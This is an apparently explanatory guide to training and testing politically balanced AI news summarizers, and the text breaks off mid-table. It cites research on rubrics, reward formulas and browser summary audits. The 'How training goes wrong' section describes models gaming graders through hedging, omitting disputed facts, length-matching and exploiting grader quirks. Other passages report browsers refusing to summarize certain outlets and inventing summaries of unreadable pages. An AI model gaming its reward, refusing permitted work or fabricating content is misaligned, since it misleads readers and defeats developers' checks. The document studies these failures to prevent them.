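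Outlets with different politics stress different facts. *To Protect and To Serve?* (Ziems, 2021) analysed 82,000 articles about 7,000 police killings and found that conservative outlets emphasised cases in which the victim was armed or attacking an officer. In Moreno-Medina and colleagues' experiment, adding that the man "was reportedly armed" reduced the share who held the officer responsible by 9 points, as much as hiding the officer's role did, and reduced support for penalties by considerably more. A summary should therefore mention a weapon when there was one and say who fired.

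Wording can be too strong as well as too vague. Saying that an officer "killed" someone describes the act, but "murdered" adds a legal verdict that only a court can give.

### When one side makes more false claims

In its first two days, the America.gov chatbot contradicted Trump on the 2020 election, the 6 January attack, climate change and Barack Obama's birthplace. If those answers were right, changing any of them to look more balanced would have made the chatbot less accurate, even though a reader who saw only those answers might conclude that it was biased against him.

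The list also reflects reporters' choice to ask about subjects on which they knew Trump's statements conflicted with the record. A list drawn from Democrats' false statements would have made the same chatbot look biased the other way. Weissert also includes the chatbot's use of "Department of Defense" instead of Trump's preferred "Department of War". That is a dispute about a name, so counting it alongside the stolen-election claim exaggerates the number of factual errors.

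Even when the claims are chosen fairly, one side may have made more errors than the other. Suppose each side in a debate makes four factual claims, and evidence refutes three of one side's and one of the other's. A summary that corrects all four errors will look harsher on the first side, but correcting only one error per side would leave two false claims uncorrected. Rewarding equal numbers of corrections would be worse still, because the model could earn full marks by correcting nothing.

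The developer should instead require the same standard of evidence for both sides. To test this, the developer can attribute a refuted claim to a speaker from the other party and check whether the grader still requires a correction. If it does, an uneven number of corrections in one story isn't a sign of bias. An uneven number over thousands of stories deserves a closer look, but it isn't proof of bias either. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) notes that political scientists have found partisan differences in susceptibility to misinformation, so errors may not even out over time.

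### Summarizing a slanted article

When a source is slanted, a summarizer can keep the slant or remove it. In *P^3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) made an early case for keeping it. They argue that a faithful summary should preserve the author's perspective as well as the facts, and that a summary that shifts an article's stance misinforms readers about what the author meant.

One study had six summarizers, including an early version of ChatGPT, summarize 500 news articles. A classifier then labeled each article and summary left, centre or right. The summary's label differed from the article's in more than half of cases. The study also introduced a system meant to prevent this. It starts from random noise and refines a whole summary over 1,000 steps, and at each step the classifier steers the text towards the article's label. The system kept the original label in only 54 to 55 percent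 of cases, though this was better than every other system in the comparison.

Some of those shifts may be errors by the classifier, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is imperfect and coarse. Its labels also changed for 57 to 61 percent of human-written reference summaries. In one example, it labeled the sentence "Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change" as right-leaning, a label few readers would choose. Short summaries probably contain too little text for it to classify reliably. These errors make the size of the problem uncertain, but they don't affect the principle that Liu and colleagues defend.

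The same example shows that a summary can be faithful to its article but still inaccurate. The article stated that a Republican Senate would limit Biden, and one summarizer repeated this. Liu and colleagues count it as an incorrect fact because Democrats narrowly won control.

Attribution avoids much of this conflict. If a user asks what the right-leaning council report says, a summarizer could write:

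> The article presents the vote as a threat to public order. It opens with injuries to three police officers and quotes the police union, which expects crime to rise.

This tells the reader about the article's slant without adopting it. If the summarizer has also read the other reports, it can add that the article leaves out the injured protesters and the 12-city study. If the user asks what happened at city hall, the summarizer has no reason to keep any one outlet's slant. In a news feed where nobody has asked for a particular article, each summary should be an account of the event.

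Neutral attribution takes more words, and a phrase like "presents the vote as a threat" is itself an interpretation. A developer can check such phrases by asking people who share the article's politics whether they are fair. Neutral attribution is safer than a system that steers summaries towards a political label. Liu and colleagues warn that people could use their method to push summaries towards partisan extremes.

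### Does training for truthfulness create a political lean?

A developer who puts accuracy first may want to reward it directly, for example by training a reward model, a separate model whose scores serve as the reward. Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained to recognise truth also tended to prefer left-leaning statements.

One study trained models of three sizes separately on four sets of true and false statements. Three sets came from Wikipedia facts, science questions and questions that often elicit false answers, and the fourth consisted of obvious facts and falsehoods that other models had written. The resulting 12 kinds of reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 cases, and the gap usually grew with the size of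 the model.

The gap might have several explanations:

- **Political content in the training data.** A search found that about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others was political. Fulay and colleagues removed this material before training, and the lean remained.
- **Writing style.** False statements and right-leaning ones might share features such as the word "not". To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a very simple model that sees only runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the machine-written facts, so style may explain that result, but it showed no clear match on the other three datasets.
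- **Associations learned earlier.** The models had already read large amounts of text before this training, and may have picked up links between scientific language and left-leaning positions. Fulay and colleagues raise the influence of earlier training as a possibility but didn't isolate it.
- **The test statements.** GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of every pair, and may have written the left-leaning statements more persuasively.
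- **The facts themselves.** Left-leaning statements might simply be true more often.

The last explanation fits the results poorly as a general account. In the models trained for truthfulness, the leftward lean was strongest on labour unions and reversed on the death penalty. Both are largely disputes about values, which facts from science or Wikipedia can't settle. Climate change, where the evidence strongly favours one side, didn't stand out in these models, though it did in three publicly available reward models trained on human preferences, which also leaned left overall. Fulay and colleagues conclude that the source of the lean remains unknown.

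The experiment shows that a score labeled "truthfulness" can contain a political preference. It used small models by today's standards and tested only reward models, so it doesn't show that a summarizer trained with them would write slanted news. Developers can check for a political preference by scoring pairs of accurate summaries that lean in opposite directions, such as the council summary with the injured officers and the one with the 12-city study. Both should get the same accuracy score. A grader that checks each sentence against the source articles is less prone to this problem than one that judges how true a text sounds.

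### An order of priority

OpenAI ranks a model's instructions by authority, and a rubric for news summaries can rank its rules in the same way, with earlier ones overriding later ones:

1. Decide whether the summary describes an article or an event.
2. State as fact only what the evidence supports. Name whoever acted if that is known, and say that it is unknown if it matters and nobody has established it.
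3. Include any fact without which the rest would mislead. If the summary reports a refuted claim, it must include the correction.
4. Attribute disputed claims and judgements to the people who make them.
5. Among the wordings that remain, choose the one that people on both sides are most likely to call fair.

Accuracy comes before approval because the reverse order would let either side remove a fact by objecting to it. But accuracy should be a pass-or-fail test, not a score to maximize. People who prefer "illegal immigrants" often defend the phrase as accurate. "Immigrants living in the country illegally" is accurate too, so both phrases pass, and the choice between them depends on the fifth rule.

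Under OpenAI's ranking, models should default to inaction when two of the highest-ranked principles conflict. A summarizer shouldn't copy this rule. Inaction is sensible when a mistake could cause serious harm, but for news it would produce refusals like those on America.gov, which also leave the reader with a distorted picture.

The second and third rules require judging what the evidence supports, and graders will sometimes get this wrong. A grader should therefore have to cite evidence that refutes a claim before demanding a correction. If it can't, the claim counts as disputed and needs only attribution.

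### Naming the immigrants and describing the violence

The council reports offer several ways to refer to the people whom the vote affects:

| Wording | Result under the order of priority |
|---|---|
| "Illegal immigrants" | Fails rule 5, because a wording that labels the action gives the same information |
| "Undocumented immigrants" | Imprecise, for the AP's reason |
| "Immigrants" | Misleading if the measure covers only people without legal status |
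| "People living in the country illegally" | Best if the sources establish that this is who the measure covers |

The story doesn't specify whom the measure covers, and federal officers can sometimes deport legal residents too, so the summary shouldn't imply that everyone affected is in the country illegally. It can instead describe what the council did, as in "The city council voted 7 to 4 to stop helping federal immigration officers." It can then attribute reasons to supporters with a sentence such as "Supporters say immigrants can now report crimes without fearing deportation." If the text of the measure turns out to protect only people without legal status, the summary should use the last wording in the table.

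For the violence, the order of priority gives something like this:

> Eleven protesters and three police officers were hurt when a rally outside turned violent. Police say protesters threw bottles first, and organisers say officers charged without warning. No footage shows who started it. Police cleared the square.

"Were hurt" hides nothing here, because readers learn that no footage shows who started the violence. The last sentence names the police because everyone agrees that they cleared the square, and "the square was cleared" would leave them out. A shorter summary could keep both groups of injured people and add only that each side blames the other.

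Suppose footage then showed officers charging before anyone threw a bottle. The police account would become a refuted claim, and the summary would have to change: "Police said protesters threw bottles first, but footage shows officers charging before that." Some right-leaning readers would probably find this less fair than the original, and a reward based only on approval would push the model back towards "each side blames the other". If the footage showed protesters throwing bottles first, the model would have to report that just as plainly, and the objections would come from left-leaning readers.

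## Writing the rubric and training on it

A developer who has ranked the aims knows which one to favor when they conflict, but must turn the ranking into a score before a model can learn from it. A grader needs questions it can answer from a summary and its sources, and the training software needs a single number. How the developer combines the answers matters as much as the questions, because reasonable criteria can together reward summaries that say very little.

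### From "be balanced" to a question that two graders answer alike

Suppose the first draft of a rubric contains the item "be balanced", which careful graders can read in different ways. The second draft changes this to "gives both sides' accounts of the violence". Two graders still disagree about the sentence "Police say protesters threw bottles first, which organisers dispute." One thinks it gives both accounts, but the other points out that the reader never learns what the organisers think happened.

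A third draft of the question settles the dispute: "If the summary gives one side's account of how the violence began, it also gives the other's, and each account says who did what." The disputed sentence now fails, and adding "Organisers say officers charged without warning" would fix it. A developer can find such gaps by having two people grade the same fifty or so summaries, then adding a rule to the question to resolve each disagreement.

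Researchers' own scales often leave key terms to the grader's judgment. Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, had graders score biased wording 2, 1 or 0, with 1 for text that "uses some emotional words but acceptable". Their two graders agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.67), but both were graduate students who placed themselves in the political centre. A liberal and a conservative might disagree about what is acceptable.

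A single overall score causes a different problem, because answers with different faults can get the same score. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim et al., 2025) rated answers to controversial questions from 0 to 5. Scores between 2 and 3 went both to neutral answers that said too little and to informative ones with a subtle slant. Separate rubric items for content and slant show which one needs fixing.

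*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a guide for graders that lists 38 techniques of political manipulation, which a developer can use as a source of ideas for the rubric. Some are easy to observe, such as different reporting verbs for the two sides, "critics say" with no critic named, or a "but" that undercuts the point before it. Others make poor rubric items. For example, "weaponized nuance", calling an issue complex to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, requires the grader to guess at a motive.

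### A rubric for the council story

This rubric is for summaries of about 80 words, written from several reports of the council vote:

| Item | Question for the grader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do the sources support every statement? | 1 or 0 |
| Causal claims | Does the summary name whoever acted if that is known, and avoid blaming anyone as a fact if it isn't? | "No" sets accuracy to 0 |
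| Coverage | How many of the ten listed points does it state? | Share of the ten |
| Wording | How many loaded terms does it use, outside attributed quotations, when a plainer one exists? | 1, minus 0.3 for each |
| Attribution | (a) Does it name the source of each disputed claim? (b) Does it use equally neutral verbs for both sides' claims? | Two of the five symmetry questions |
| Weight | (c) Does it give both groups' injuries in one sentence, or neither? (d) Does it give both accounts of the violence, or neither? (e) Does it present any forecast as a forecast, and any study as a finding about the places studied? | Three of the five symmetry questions |

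The symmetry score is the share of questions (a) to (e) that the summary passes. The ten points are the vote, the supporters' reason, the union's forecast, the 12-city study, the injured protesters, the injured officers, the police account, the organisers' account, the lack of footage, and the clearing of the square. A shorter summary would need fewer points.

Someone has to write a new list for each story, preferably before seeing any summaries. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025), for example, annotators highlighted the most important passage in each opinion piece, and a model rewrote the passages as key points. Coverage is the share of key points that a summary includes. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's own points that come from the right sources. A summary with three of the four key points and one point from elsewhere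 scores 0.75 on both.

Ri and colleagues then built 370 pairs of articles and summaries with known scores and tested which automatic graders could recover them. A prompted language model's faithfulness scores correlated well with the true ones (0.71), but when it had to pick the more faithful of two summaries of the same article, it was right only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. AlignScore, which was built to check factual consistency, had a slightly lower correlation (0.65) but picked correctly 77 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning compares summaries of the same story, so the second test is the relevant one. The prompted model was small and is now old, and a current one would probably do better.

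### Combining the scores

Summary P is the two-views summary from earlier:

> The council voted 7 to 4 to stop helping federal immigration officers. Supporters say immigrants can now report crime without fear. The police union says crime will now rise.

Summary Q has more in it, and more wrong with it:

> The city council voted 7 to 4 to stop helping federal officers round up immigrants. Supporters say immigrants can now report crime without fear. Eleven protesters were hurt when a rally outside turned violent. Organisers say officers charged without warning. Three police officers were also hurt, and police claim protesters threw bottles first. No footage shows who started it. A study of 12 other cities found no change in crime after similar votes. The police union predicts a rise in this one.

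Q loses 0.3 for "round up". It fails two symmetry questions, because it writes that the police "claim" but the organisers "say", and because it puts the two groups' injuries in different sentences. It states nine of the ten points, leaving out the clearing of the square. P states three, and its symmetry score is perfect partly because it never mentions the violence and so can't describe it unevenly.

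| | Wording | Symmetry | Coverage | Accuracy | Plain mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | **0.825** | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.80 | **0.585** |

The plain mean prefers P, a summary that omits the riot and the only study. The last column uses a different formula:

reward = accuracy × coverage × (wording + symmetry) / 2

This gives P a score of 1 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30 and Q a score of 1 × 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585. Averaging suits items that can make up for each other, as careful wording can partly make up for a small asymmetry. Calm wording can't make up for missing facts, and nothing makes up for a false statement, so the scores for completeness and accuracy should multiply the rest.

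The formula also changes what the model learns to do next. If Q dropped every sentence about the violence, its coverage would fall to 0.4 but its symmetry would rise to 1.0. This would lower the plain mean by only 0.025, which a model could easily recover elsewhere, but it would lower the product by 0.245.

Any formula sets how much each fault lowers a summary's score. Replacing "round up" would raise Q's product by 0.135, and adding a missing point would raise it by 0.065, so one loaded term lowers the score about as much as two missing points. A developer who disagrees with that weighting should change the numbers before training starts. Multiplying by a pass-or-fail score also means that if all of a model's summaries of a story contain an error, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that story.

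### Relying on a system prompt

A system prompt is the easiest way to apply the rubric, and it can change a model's answers a lot. When Hoffmann and colleagues put a description of neutrality before each question, their grader rated about 80 percent of answers from PaLM 2, an old Google model, as neutral, up from about 40 percent. But on the topics in their dataset, the share of answers with supporting details fell from 56 to 37 percent and the share that oversimplified the issue rose from 37 to 58 percent, which made the answers more like summary P.

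Other researchers found similar drawbacks. Huang and colleagues tried four prompts against bias in news summaries. With these prompts, summaries from all three model families named fewer of the people, organisations and places in the source articles. The prompts also did almost nothing to preserve the sources' attitudes towards the main people in a story. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness. The instructions raised its score for treating opposing topics alike from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but lowered its helpfulness score from 64.3 to 52.4 percent.

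A prompt is still worth writing. It's a quick way to find out whether the neutrality target makes sense, and the trained models in Hoffmann and colleagues' tests also did better with one.

### Learning from reference summaries

Developers can also train a model to imitate summaries written by experts. Lee and colleagues did this in 2022 with the AllSides reports and summaries described earlier. Their model, now of historical interest, wrote a neutral headline first and then a matching summary, because they had noticed that headlines reveal an article's slant especially clearly.

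They measured charged wording with a word list that rates how positive and how stirring each word is:

1. Remove every word that also appears in the expert's summary, so that an unavoidable word such as "riot" doesn't count.
2. Keep only the clearly positive or clearly negative words.
3. Add up how stirring they are.

The source articles averaged 10.40 on the bias measure. A model trained on ordinary news summaries scored 3.32, and the same model trained on the experts' summaries scored 2.85. Having it write the headline first lowered the score to 2.53. Across 50 pairs of summaries, the measure matched non-American readers' judgments of which was more biased 80 percent of the time.

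Lower scores didn't always mean better summaries. One article reported that Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee had requested documents from 81 people and organisations close to Donald Trump. The headline-first model used calm language but wrongly attributed the request to the House intelligence committee. The version without headlines copied a sentence from the right-leaning article calling an earlier investigation "a waste of time and taxpayer money". The measure is a sum, so a shorter summary can also score lower. *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation* (2021), a forerunner of this work, recommended judging neutrality and comprehensiveness together.

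Later researchers gave the model more help. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) describes a model that learns from expert summaries with two added penalties for bias. Lei and Huang instead gave the model a chart of the events in the left, centre and right reports. Their software builds the chart in four steps:

1. It finds the words that describe events, such as "voted" or "charged".
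2. It labels any moral judgement attached to each event, such as harm or fairness.
3. It links events within a report by time, cause, containment or identity.
4. It links mentions of the same event across the three reports.

The summarizer receives the chart both as a text table and as a set of numbers that training can adjust. The chart helps with selection bias because its links across reports show what every outlet covered and what only one included.

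Lei and Huang used Lee and colleagues' data, with 2,452 sets of articles for training and 307 for testing. They added a polarization score, the probability (out of 100) that a classifier assigns to a summary being left- or right-leaning instead of centrist. Lower is better in both columns:

| Model | Polarization | Charged wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.25 | 5.52 |
| GPT-3.5 with one example of a neutral summary | 44.29 | 4.08 |
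| GPT-3.5 with an example and event reasoning | 32.37 | 3.62 |
| Llama 2 trained on expert summaries | 30.30 | 2.81 |
| Llama 2 trained on expert summaries, with the chart | 27.89 | 2.46 |

The chart helped reduce polarization, but examples accounted for most of the drop. A single example accounts for almost three-quarters of GPT-3.5's total drop. Part of that drop may be a change of style, since the classifier could be responding to text that reads like an AllSides summary.

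Human graders also preferred the summaries that used the chart. With it, Llama 2's scores out of 100 rose from 85 to 90 for unbiased selection, from 68 to 84 for avoiding invented content, and from 74 to 87 for keeping important content. GPT-4 without the chart scored higher on keeping important content (97) but lower on unbiased selection (79). The gains are surprising given how unreliable the chart is. The software that labels moral judgements had an F1 score of only 41 out of 100, and the part that finds causes scored 56.

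For the council story, the chart would have the same weakness as a list of shared facts. A model that has learned to give less weight to details from a single outlet might drop the supporters' main reason.

### Learning from preference pairs

Preference pairs are useful when good reference summaries are scarce. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) describes a way to produce them without human raters. Suppose a model summarizes 20 reports on the council vote and relies too heavily on the right-leaning ones. The software has the model write two more summaries, one with two right-leaning reports removed and one with two reports from the most neglected group removed instead. A program then estimates how well each of the three summaries covers each report. The summary with the most even coverage becomes the preferred one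 in the pair, and the one with the least even coverage becomes the rejected one.

Li and colleagues also correct for tilt across a whole set of summaries. If half of a model's summaries favour the left by 4 points and half favour the right by 4, the average gap per summary is 4 but the overall tilt is zero. If they all favour the left by 4, both figures are 4. Their training method gives more weight to preferred summaries that help a group the model has neglected, and to rejected summaries that make the tilt worse.

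Li and colleagues' method reduced Llama 3.1's average gap from 5.14 to 4.53 and its overall tilt from 1.30 to 0.50. Prompting reduced them to 4.80 and 0.79, but it also lowered the summaries' scores for fluency, relevance and factuality, as graded by a model. Human raters compared 30 pairs of summaries and found the method fairer than ordinary preference training in 18 and less fair in nine.

The experiments used product reviews and tweets, so the results may not carry over to news. The method also aims to give every document the same chance of coverage. Like ratio fairness, it would therefore reproduce any imbalance in the documents a search tool finds.

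Ri and colleagues made their pairs from quality scores instead. Their model wrote nine summaries of each input, and a second model scored them for coverage and faithfulness. Keeping the best of the nine beat every prompting method they tried, including having several copies of the model debate. Training on preferences made from those scores improved the results further, especially for faithfulness. A developer with a working rubric can start by picking the best of several summaries, which requires no training and quickly shows what the rubric rewards.

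### Reinforcement learning against a rubric

Reinforcement learning can use bad examples as well as good ones. Hoffmann and colleagues had four writers produce 300 answers, some neutral and some deliberately slanted, on 89 controversial topics. The writers found the slanted answers much quicker to write, and even cathartic. Only 132 answers were good enough to imitate, but all 300, with their human ratings, could be used to train the reward model.

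After imitation alone, 97 percent of the model's answers passed as neutral, so reinforcement learning had little room to improve neutrality and added only two points. It improved quality much more, raising the share of answers with supporting details from 60 to 85 percent and the share that avoided oversimplification from 69 to 91 percent. Without the imitation step, only about 84 percent of answers were neutral, worse than picking the best of ten answers from the untrained model. A summarizer should therefore probably learn from reference summaries first, which would also reduce the number of stories on which every attempt scores zero.

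Hoffmann and colleagues' definition of neutrality would need changing for news. They deliberately gave peer-reviewed studies and widespread moral positions equal standing, and they left out topics with a scientific consensus. A reward model trained on their ratings might not penalize a summary that treats the 12-city study as one more opinion.

In 2026, Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, published the most direct attempt to train a model for political balance. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half the prompts ask how good or bad something is, such as a left-wing or right-wing policy, and the model earns a reward for answering helpfully. The other half are open requests of the form "Tell me about [topic]". For each topic, another model had already written a subtly left-leaning answer and a subtly right-leaning one, called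 anchors. The grader uses these anchors to place the new answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and a score of 3 earns the highest reward.

The reward for these open requests multiplies balance by helpfulness. The last column shows what adding them would have given:

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Product (used) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Slightly slanted and helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
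| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strongly slanted and helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced but useless | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Adding the scores would rate a noncommittal answer the same as a useful one with a slight slant, and a useless answer the same as a strongly slanted one. Multiplying them ranks the more useful answer higher in both cases.

Phan and colleagues tested models on 1,000 pairs of requests about matched subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. With training, their model's score for even rhetoric rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the larger models they compared, scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent. On Anthropic's paired prompts, which Phan and colleagues didn't use for training, the trained model's even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 percent.

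These are large gains from little data, but none of the prompts involves summarizing an article. For news, a developer could keep the open requests, replace the helpfulness score with coverage of listed points, and use slanted summaries of each story as anchors. The left- and right-leaning council reports could serve as anchors with few changes. The anchors have to be equally slanted. If the left one is extreme and the right one mild, the midpoint between them leans left. Phan and colleagues checked four models as anchor writers and chose Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced usable pairs 98 percent of the time. By comparison, 55 percent of GPT-5.5's pairs were too alike to be useful. A midpoint is also the wrong target where the evidence favours one side, so accuracy still has to come first.

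*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model on answers labeled with one of four degrees of slant, in the hope that the label "UNBIASED" will then produce more even-handed answers than ordinary training does. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a rubric-based reward with an adjustable term for political lean. At the term's highest setting, the model learns from answers selected by political lean, and the rest of the reward only breaks ties. The same method can therefore produce a partisan summarizer as easily as a neutral one, so developers have good reason to publish their reward formula along with the rubric.

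### How training goes wrong

A model under training looks for whatever earns points, and neutrality offers several shortcuts:

| Fault | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | "The council voted on a sensitive measure that has divided the city." | Wording and symmetry scores rise while coverage falls |
| Omitting disputed facts | The summary reports the vote and the injuries, but neither account of how the violence began | The same kinds of points disappear from many stories |
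| Matching length but not substance | "Police say protesters threw bottles first. Organisers say events unfolded quite differently." | Word counts match, but only one account says who did what |
| Exploiting the grader's quirks | "According to officials, the council voted 7 to 4." | The training grader's scores rise, but other graders' scores and people's ratings don't |

**Hedging** is the best-documented shortcut. Phan and colleagues report that a reward for even rhetoric alone pushes a model to add caveats, refuse, or present both sides without answering. A reward for helpfulness alone pushes it to argue for whatever the prompt suggests. Training on both kinds of prompt in one run and multiplying the scores blocked both shortcuts. Hoffmann and colleagues' checks for supporting details and oversimplification would also catch a hedging model, because its answers contain few facts to count.

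A coverage score reduces omission but doesn't eliminate it, because a model can state the easy points, such as the vote and the clearing of the square, and skip disputed ones that might make its summary less symmetrical. The remedy is to score the disputed points separately or make a few of them compulsory. Huang and colleagues found that coverage dropped after prompting, which is a reason to check for skipped points from the first day of training.

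Anthropic rejected a test of matched length, pointing out that it would miss an answer of the right length that uses "notably more persuasive language". Its own criterion requires similar depth and evidence, which is better but leaves more to the grader's judgement. For a short summary, question (d) can be enough if it includes the third-draft requirement that each account identify who did what.

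**Grader quirks** are harder to anticipate. If a grader gives credit for every "according to", the model will learn to attribute everything, including a vote count that nobody disputes. Attributing an undisputed fact makes it look like an opinion, which Wikipedia's neutrality policy warns against. A weak grader can also make results worse even when it isn't used for training. When Huang and colleagues had the largest model in each family pick the fairest of several summaries, this improved one fairness measure for Llama, barely changed the results for Qwen, and worsened most measures for Gemma.

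The usual remedy is to test with a different grader from the one that supplies the reward. Phan and colleagues trained with Gemini 3.1 Pro and reported results from GPT-5.5, then repeated the test with three more graders, including Gemini. The trained model had the best average under all four. Gemini's score for its rhetoric was slightly lower than GPT-5.5's (56.6 against 61.5 percent), so the model doesn't seem to have learned only how to score well with Gemini. But DeepSeek's grader gave it only 45.2 percent, and all four graders used the same written instructions, so they may share mistakes. A developer can look for these mistakes by pausing training at intervals and having people from both sides rate the summaries whose rewards have risen most.

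## Testing a trained summarizer

Checks during training can catch a shortcut while the model is learning it, but a finished summarizer also needs a test with stories, prompts and graders not used in training. Researchers have run large tests on commercial browsers and chatbots. Some of the results seem to contradict each other, in large part because the tests counted different things.

### A test procedure

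A developer can build the test from four comparisons:

1. Compare each source with its summary. Check every sentence against the source, then code the problem, blame, judgement and remedy in both texts and record the direction of any change. Softening 30 percent of the articles on each side gives the same average as softening 60 percent on one side and none on the other.
2. Swap the parties in each story and have a grader compare the two summaries.
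3. Show the summaries and their sources to a politically mixed panel, and report each side's approval separately.
4. Let the system find its own sources, and record what it reads.

The swap test needs many stories. Suppose a developer swaps 200 of them, and the grader finds equal treatment in 156 pairs, better treatment of the left in 30 and better treatment of the right in 14. Only the 44 unequal pairs help show whether the model leans to one side. If it had no lean, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would occur by chance in about one test in 40. With 50 stories and similar proportions, the split would be about 8 to 3, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance in more than one test in five.

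Panels need to be large to measure the gap in approval between the two sides precisely. If 100 people from each side rate a summary and about 60 percent approve, the margin of error on that gap is roughly 14 points. Measuring the gap to within 5 points takes about 740 ratings per side, and more if the same people rate many summaries.

The developer should also mix in some summaries with known faults. If the panel or the grader passes the riot summary of the council story, its approval of the model's own summaries is weak evidence that they are neutral.

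### How accurate browser summaries are

The browser audit by Xia and colleagues is the most thorough example of the first comparison. They sampled 15,000 political articles that 15 American outlets published between January 2024 and June 2025. Five outlets lean left, five are centrist and five lean right. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and ran each browser's built-in summary function. All three browsers produced usable summaries of 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331.

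Testing the products people use revealed faults that a laboratory test would miss. Chrome sometimes wrote a plausible summary of a page it couldn't read because a CAPTCHA (a check that the visitor is human) was blocking the article. Xia and colleagues threw out 484 of the 14,212 summaries from Chrome's first round for this reason. The browsers also consistently refused to summarize Breitbart and ZeroHedge, so the audit dropped both. Nobody has established why they refused. Both outlets are on the right, so the audit's main figures leave out a political imbalance in the refusals.

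GPT-5.5 measured accuracy by splitting each summary into sentences and checking each one against the article. Its labels matched human labels for 94 percent of a sample of 880 sentences. On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The remaining 14.7 percent contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted.

| Browser | Supported sentences | Unverifiable | Contradicted | Summaries with every sentence supported |
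|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 9.9% | 1.8% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 14.3% | 2.4% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 12.1% |

Edge has the best average, but a Comet user is more likely to get an error-free summary. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets in any browser.

An annotator then sorted the 163 faulty sentences in the sample by type. Attribution errors were the largest group, with 51 sentences. They often arise when a summarizer merges two speakers, turning "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y". In the council story, that would produce "Police and organisers said protesters threw bottles and officers charged", a joint account that neither side gave. Another 37 sentences overstated something the article only implied.

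Nine sentences, about 1 percent of the sample, contained invented claims. Each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten had an invented claim. Another 38 faulty sentences only added true background or used text from elsewhere on the page. Counting these as accurate would raise the sample's accuracy from 81 to 86 percent.

### How often browsers removed or added slant

GPT-5.2 rated the ideology of every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. The summary was less slanted than the original for 28.3 percent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 percent of right-leaning ones. Neutral articles got neutral summaries 94.7 percent of the time.

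Xia and colleagues put the rate of added slant at 2.6 percent, but this appears to be an average of the leftward and rightward rates. In total, 5.3 percent of neutral articles gained a slant, and neutral articles were the most common kind. For a typical browser, then, about 1,650 articles lost some slant and about 440 gained some, a ratio of less than four to one.

Counting the texts that went in and came out gives a different picture of each browser:

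| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 2,919 | 8,381 | 2,477 |
| Edge summaries | 2,182 | 10,303 | 1,292 |
| Chrome summaries | 2,294 | 9,350 | 2,133 |
| Comet summaries | 2,666 | 8,642 | 2,469 |

Comet toned down 19 percent of right-leaning articles, but nearly as many other articles became right-leaning, so the number of right-leaning texts barely changed. Edge cut the number of left-leaning texts by a quarter and right-leaning texts by almost half. Its summaries were more neutral on average, but as a set they leaned further left than the articles, because the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning texts rose from 1.2 to 1.7.

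The direction of the shift also depended on the topic. Among neutral articles about immigration, 10 percent got left-leaning summaries and 2 percent got right-leaning ones. Summaries also reduced the slant of 36 percent of right-leaning immigration articles but only 16 percent of left-leaning ones. For Israel and the Middle East the pattern reversed, and summaries reduced the slant of 45 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones. An overall average could hide both tilts. The council story belongs to one of the topics with the strongest leftward shift.

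Summaries may also pick up a slant from the publisher's name. Of the articles labeled neutral from right-leaning outlets, 9 percent got right-leaning summaries and 1 percent got left-leaning ones. Of those from left-leaning outlets, 6 percent got left-leaning summaries and almost none got right-leaning ones. However, the articles themselves may have differed in ways that the neutral label missed. Rerunning the summarizer with the outlet's name removed from the page would help separate the two explanations.

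The summaries were also calmer in some ways. They expressed less anger than the original in 56.1 percent of angry articles, but less fear in only 21.2 percent of fearful ones. For 11.7 percent of articles without fear, the summaries added some, usually by dropping hedges and context. Sometimes changing the order of the information was enough to add fear. One article began with firefighters bringing a fire under control, but its summaries began with the fire breaking out.

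Grader errors may account for some of the measured reduction in slant. The grader, GPT-5.2, gave the same ideology label as a human annotator on 80 of 100 texts. If it labels a neutral article as slanted and then labels the summary correctly, the audit records a reduction in slant that didn't happen. A developer can estimate this effect by having people write faithful summaries of the same articles and running them through the same grader.

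### Why criticism of Republicans survived more often

GPT-5.2 also rated each text's stance towards each party. The table gives the share of articles whose summaries took a more neutral stance:

| Article's stance | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
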